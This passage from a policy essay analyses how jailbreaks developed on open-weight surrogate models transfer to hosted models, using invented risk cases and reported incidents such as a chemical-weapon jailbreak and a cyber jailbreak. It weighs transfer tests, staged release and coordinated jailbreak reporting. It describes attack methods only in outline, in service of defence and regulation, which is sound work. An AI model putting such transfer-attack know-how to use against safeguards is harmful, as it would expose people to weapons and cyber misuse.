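Williams and colleagues reply that the total risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the existing riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together. The last condition looks weakest for surrogates, since attacks on image-reading agents transferred much better when researchers developed them on two open models instead of one.

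An answer that is correct for each release on its own can still be wrong for all of them together. Two hypothetical cases illustrate this. In both, a group has a 2% chance of jailbreaking a hosted model without a surrogate, and a successful jailbreak would cause $50 million of harm.

In the first case, ten developers publish nearly identical models in the same month. Any one of these models raises the group's chance from 2% to 10%, and the other nine don't raise it further. Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have changed nothing. But if all ten had withheld their models, the chance would have stayed at 2%.

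In the second case, developers publish thirty quite different models over several years, and each gives the group a separate 1% chance of finding a jailbreak that works. After *n* releases, the group's chance of success is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99ⁿ. The first release adds 0.98 of a percentage point and the thirtieth adds 0.73, so a regulator that ignored increases below one point would approve every release, even though together they raise the chance to 27.5%.

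| Invented case | Added by one release | Added by all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten interchangeable models | Nothing, given the other nine | 8 points, or $4 million |
| Thirty different models | 0.7 to 1 point, or $0.4–0.5 million | 25.5 points, or $12.8 million |

Real surrogates probably fall between these cases. In the image experiment, adding a second model helped a lot, but adding two more hardly helped.

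Courts have faced something like the first case. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause the disease. Each company can say that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

The second case depends on what the regulator compares each release with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It warns that if regulators use the latter, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same worry about baselines that keep moving. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*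 (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the developer's previous ones.

Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the surrogates available in January 2026, would show the growing total. Blocking the thirtieth release still wouldn't be sensible, because the other twenty-nine would remain available and the group's chance would fall by less than a percentage point. That one more release adds little can be a good argument against blocking a particular late release, but it doesn't justify leaving transfer unmeasured. A regulator that tracked the total each year might well decide that improving the hosted models' defences was the cheapest way to reduce it.

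### Attackers who don't need a surrogate

Attackers often succeed with only query access to a closed model. On GPT-4o, disguising a request with a template worked far better than any prompt developed on an open model. If that is typical, a rule about open models used as surrogates to develop attacks would burden their developers and leave hosted models almost as exposed as before.

CDT made a broader version of this argument, warning that government could lose the benefits of openness if it regulated open models widely over "speculative risks". It wanted more rigorous research into particular marginal risks first.

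The objection is convincing for weakly defended models but less so for the best-defended ones, where attackers have a greater need for a surrogate. Those models are also likely to be among the most capable, so a successful jailbreak could do more harm. Jailbreaks are now known to transfer, but the size of the risk is still speculative, so CDT's demand for research is fair. Requiring tests would also be much less of a burden than restricting releases, although small developers would still face some expense.

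### Whether hosted providers can stop the attacks

Another objection is that the attacked company should deal with the problem because it has the tools to do so. The strength of this objection depends on whether the company's defences stop transferred attacks.

Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work with researchers testing AI safeguards. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. The model returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Nothing suggests that this jailbreak was developed on a surrogate model, but a filter that recognises a technique should work wherever the technique came from.

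The 99% figure is for a technique Anthropic already knew about, and new attacks are harder to stop. In the *STACK* experiment, a third of the attacks developed entirely on a stand-in system got through layered filters. An attacker with a stand-in can do most of the preparation before the provider has anything to analyse, so a quick patch may prevent the second use of a jailbreak but not the first. That might be good enough for fraud, where the damage builds up over many uses, but perhaps not for weapons advice, where a single use may do too much harm.

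Companies also disagree about how easy the fixes are. Google has said that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But these methods only help if the provider receives the examples and acts on them. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

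A government that responds to every jailbreak by restricting the closed model could push users towards models with no provider to restrict. In *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, Stan (2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban, saying that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with its open-weight model GLM-5.2.

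The hosted provider should carry the main duty because only it can repair its model. But its defences depend partly on how early it learns about an attack, and the developer of an open model could, with modest effort, help it learn sooner.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Open weights let defenders look for the same flaws. Tse and colleagues say that red teams can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the same public tools, and that defenders can run open models on their own systems without depending on a few closed providers.

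An open-weight release helps outside researchers study attacks on hosted models more than it helps the providers of those models. A provider can already inspect its own model's weights. It can still use a new open model to learn which attacks are likely to transfer, but academics need such a surrogate much more because they have no access to the hosted model's internals. Their discoveries protect the hosted model only if they reach the provider.

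Timing matters too, because defenders who get no warning of a release must finish their repairs before attackers finish their jailbreaks. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, access then widened, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay was meant to limit dual-use risks from the model itself, but it could also give hosted providers time to test their defences.

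### Tracing a jailbreak to its source

A rule that held developers responsible for transferred attacks would be unfair if nobody could tell whose model the attacker had used. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying the base model a variant came from, and watermarks that identify copies of weights after modification. People can defeat both with some effort. Both are also designed to identify models, but the hosted provider will usually have only a prompt. If the attacker developed that prompt on four models together, it has no single source.

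The difficulty of tracing a jailbreak to one open model is a strong objection to liability after the fact. In the asbestos example, everyone at least knows where the worker was employed. A court in a jailbreak case might not know which of a hundred open models the attacker had downloaded, and holding all of their developers liable would be absurd.

This objection is much weaker against duties that apply before release, because a developer can test how well attacks transfer from its own model without knowing who will later use the model.

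### What a regulator could do

A regulator has at least four tools, which it could combine.

| Tool | Main cost | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer test before release | Testing time and access to competitors' models | Attacks that work on current hosted models | Later modifications, future targets, many combinations of models |
| Notice to hosted providers | A delay, and an early look for competitors | Weaknesses that providers find and fix in time | Providers that get no notice, and slow repairs |
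| Shared reporting of jailbreaks | Running a secure reporting service | Any jailbreak that an honest finder reports, whatever its source | Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret |
| Duties on hosted providers alone | Stronger defences, and more wrongly blocked users | Attacks from any source that the defences recognise | First uses of new attacks, and badly run providers |

**A transfer test before release** is the most direct tool, but nobody seems to have proposed it as a legal requirement. Bengio and colleagues say that developers shouldn't release open models without evaluating risks, including with extra tests for modified versions, but they don't list transfer among those tests. The nearest precedent is about releasing benchmark materials rather than models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) advises that decisions about publishing these materials should consider a weakness's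 "transferability", its severity and how easy it is to patch.

A useful test would have to measure how much the new weights add to what an attacker can already do with query access and older surrogates. Testing combinations of models could quickly get expensive. With ten older surrogates, testing the new model alone and then with each older one takes 11 tests, but testing it with every possible combination of them takes 1,024, so a regulator would have to test only a sample.

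Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid voluntary testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. A developer would create such a record by measuring strong transfer and releasing the model anyway. A mandatory test would remove the legal advantage of not testing, but in the United States it might face a constitutional challenge. CDT argues that rules on open models may have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech.

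**Notice to hosted providers** means that the releasing developer gives the main hosted providers the weights, or at least a warning, some weeks before publication. The EU code lists staged access as one possible safeguard, and Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows that an open-weight developer can work this way, although neither was aimed at protecting competitors.

Giving hosted providers the weights before release has one large advantage over a test by the releasing developer, because providers can try attacks on their own unreleased models and internal filters, which no outsider can reach. They also have a commercial reason to test thoroughly. The drawbacks are that a competitor sees the product early, someone may leak the weights, and somebody has to decide which providers to include. Kapoor and colleagues warn that identifying a need for companies to coordinate doesn't make them do it. A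 safety institute could hold the weights and run the tests for everyone, which would reduce the commercial problem but add to the institute's workload.

**Shared reporting of jailbreaks** has by far the most support. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected developer, host and agency, and to the public after a delay. The paper behind that proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues), gives jailbreaks that transfer between providers as a reason for urgency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse, modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would warn all affected companies at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish.

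A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may be unable to tell everyone affected. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks that could help with weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether these allow reports to other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows them. Reporting can be slow even when no agreement restricts it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their system, FLARE-AI, requires as few as six answers and prepares one report for many recipients, but when it launched in July 2026 it could deliver reports to only a few of them.

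Companies have begun to share information under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November the Forum proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A shared rating could help a clearinghouse decide which reports to handle first. The main danger of sharing reports is a leak, because one report might describe an attack that works on many unrepaired models. Longpre and Appel recognise that transferable flaws make early disclosure riskier.

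**Duties on hosted providers alone.** The EU code already comes close to placing duties only on hosted providers, since it requires them to reassess when their safeguards weaken. This approach also fits NTIA's advice to consider whether officials could deal with a risk downstream. It places no burden on open developers and covers jailbreaks made without a surrogate. But it gives the developer of an open model no reason to warn anyone, and its success depends on how well the least careful provider of a dangerous model follows the rules.

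Shared reporting and duties on hosted providers are the best place to start, because neither requires knowing where a jailbreak came from. Notice would be worth adding for open models that are likely to resemble a hosted one closely, for example because the developer trained them on the hosted model's answers. The case for a compulsory transfer test is weaker until someone shows that surrogates add much to what attackers can do with queries alone. Safety institutes could find out by testing a sample of major releases. Reporting services could help by asking finders which model, if any, they used to develop the jailbreak.
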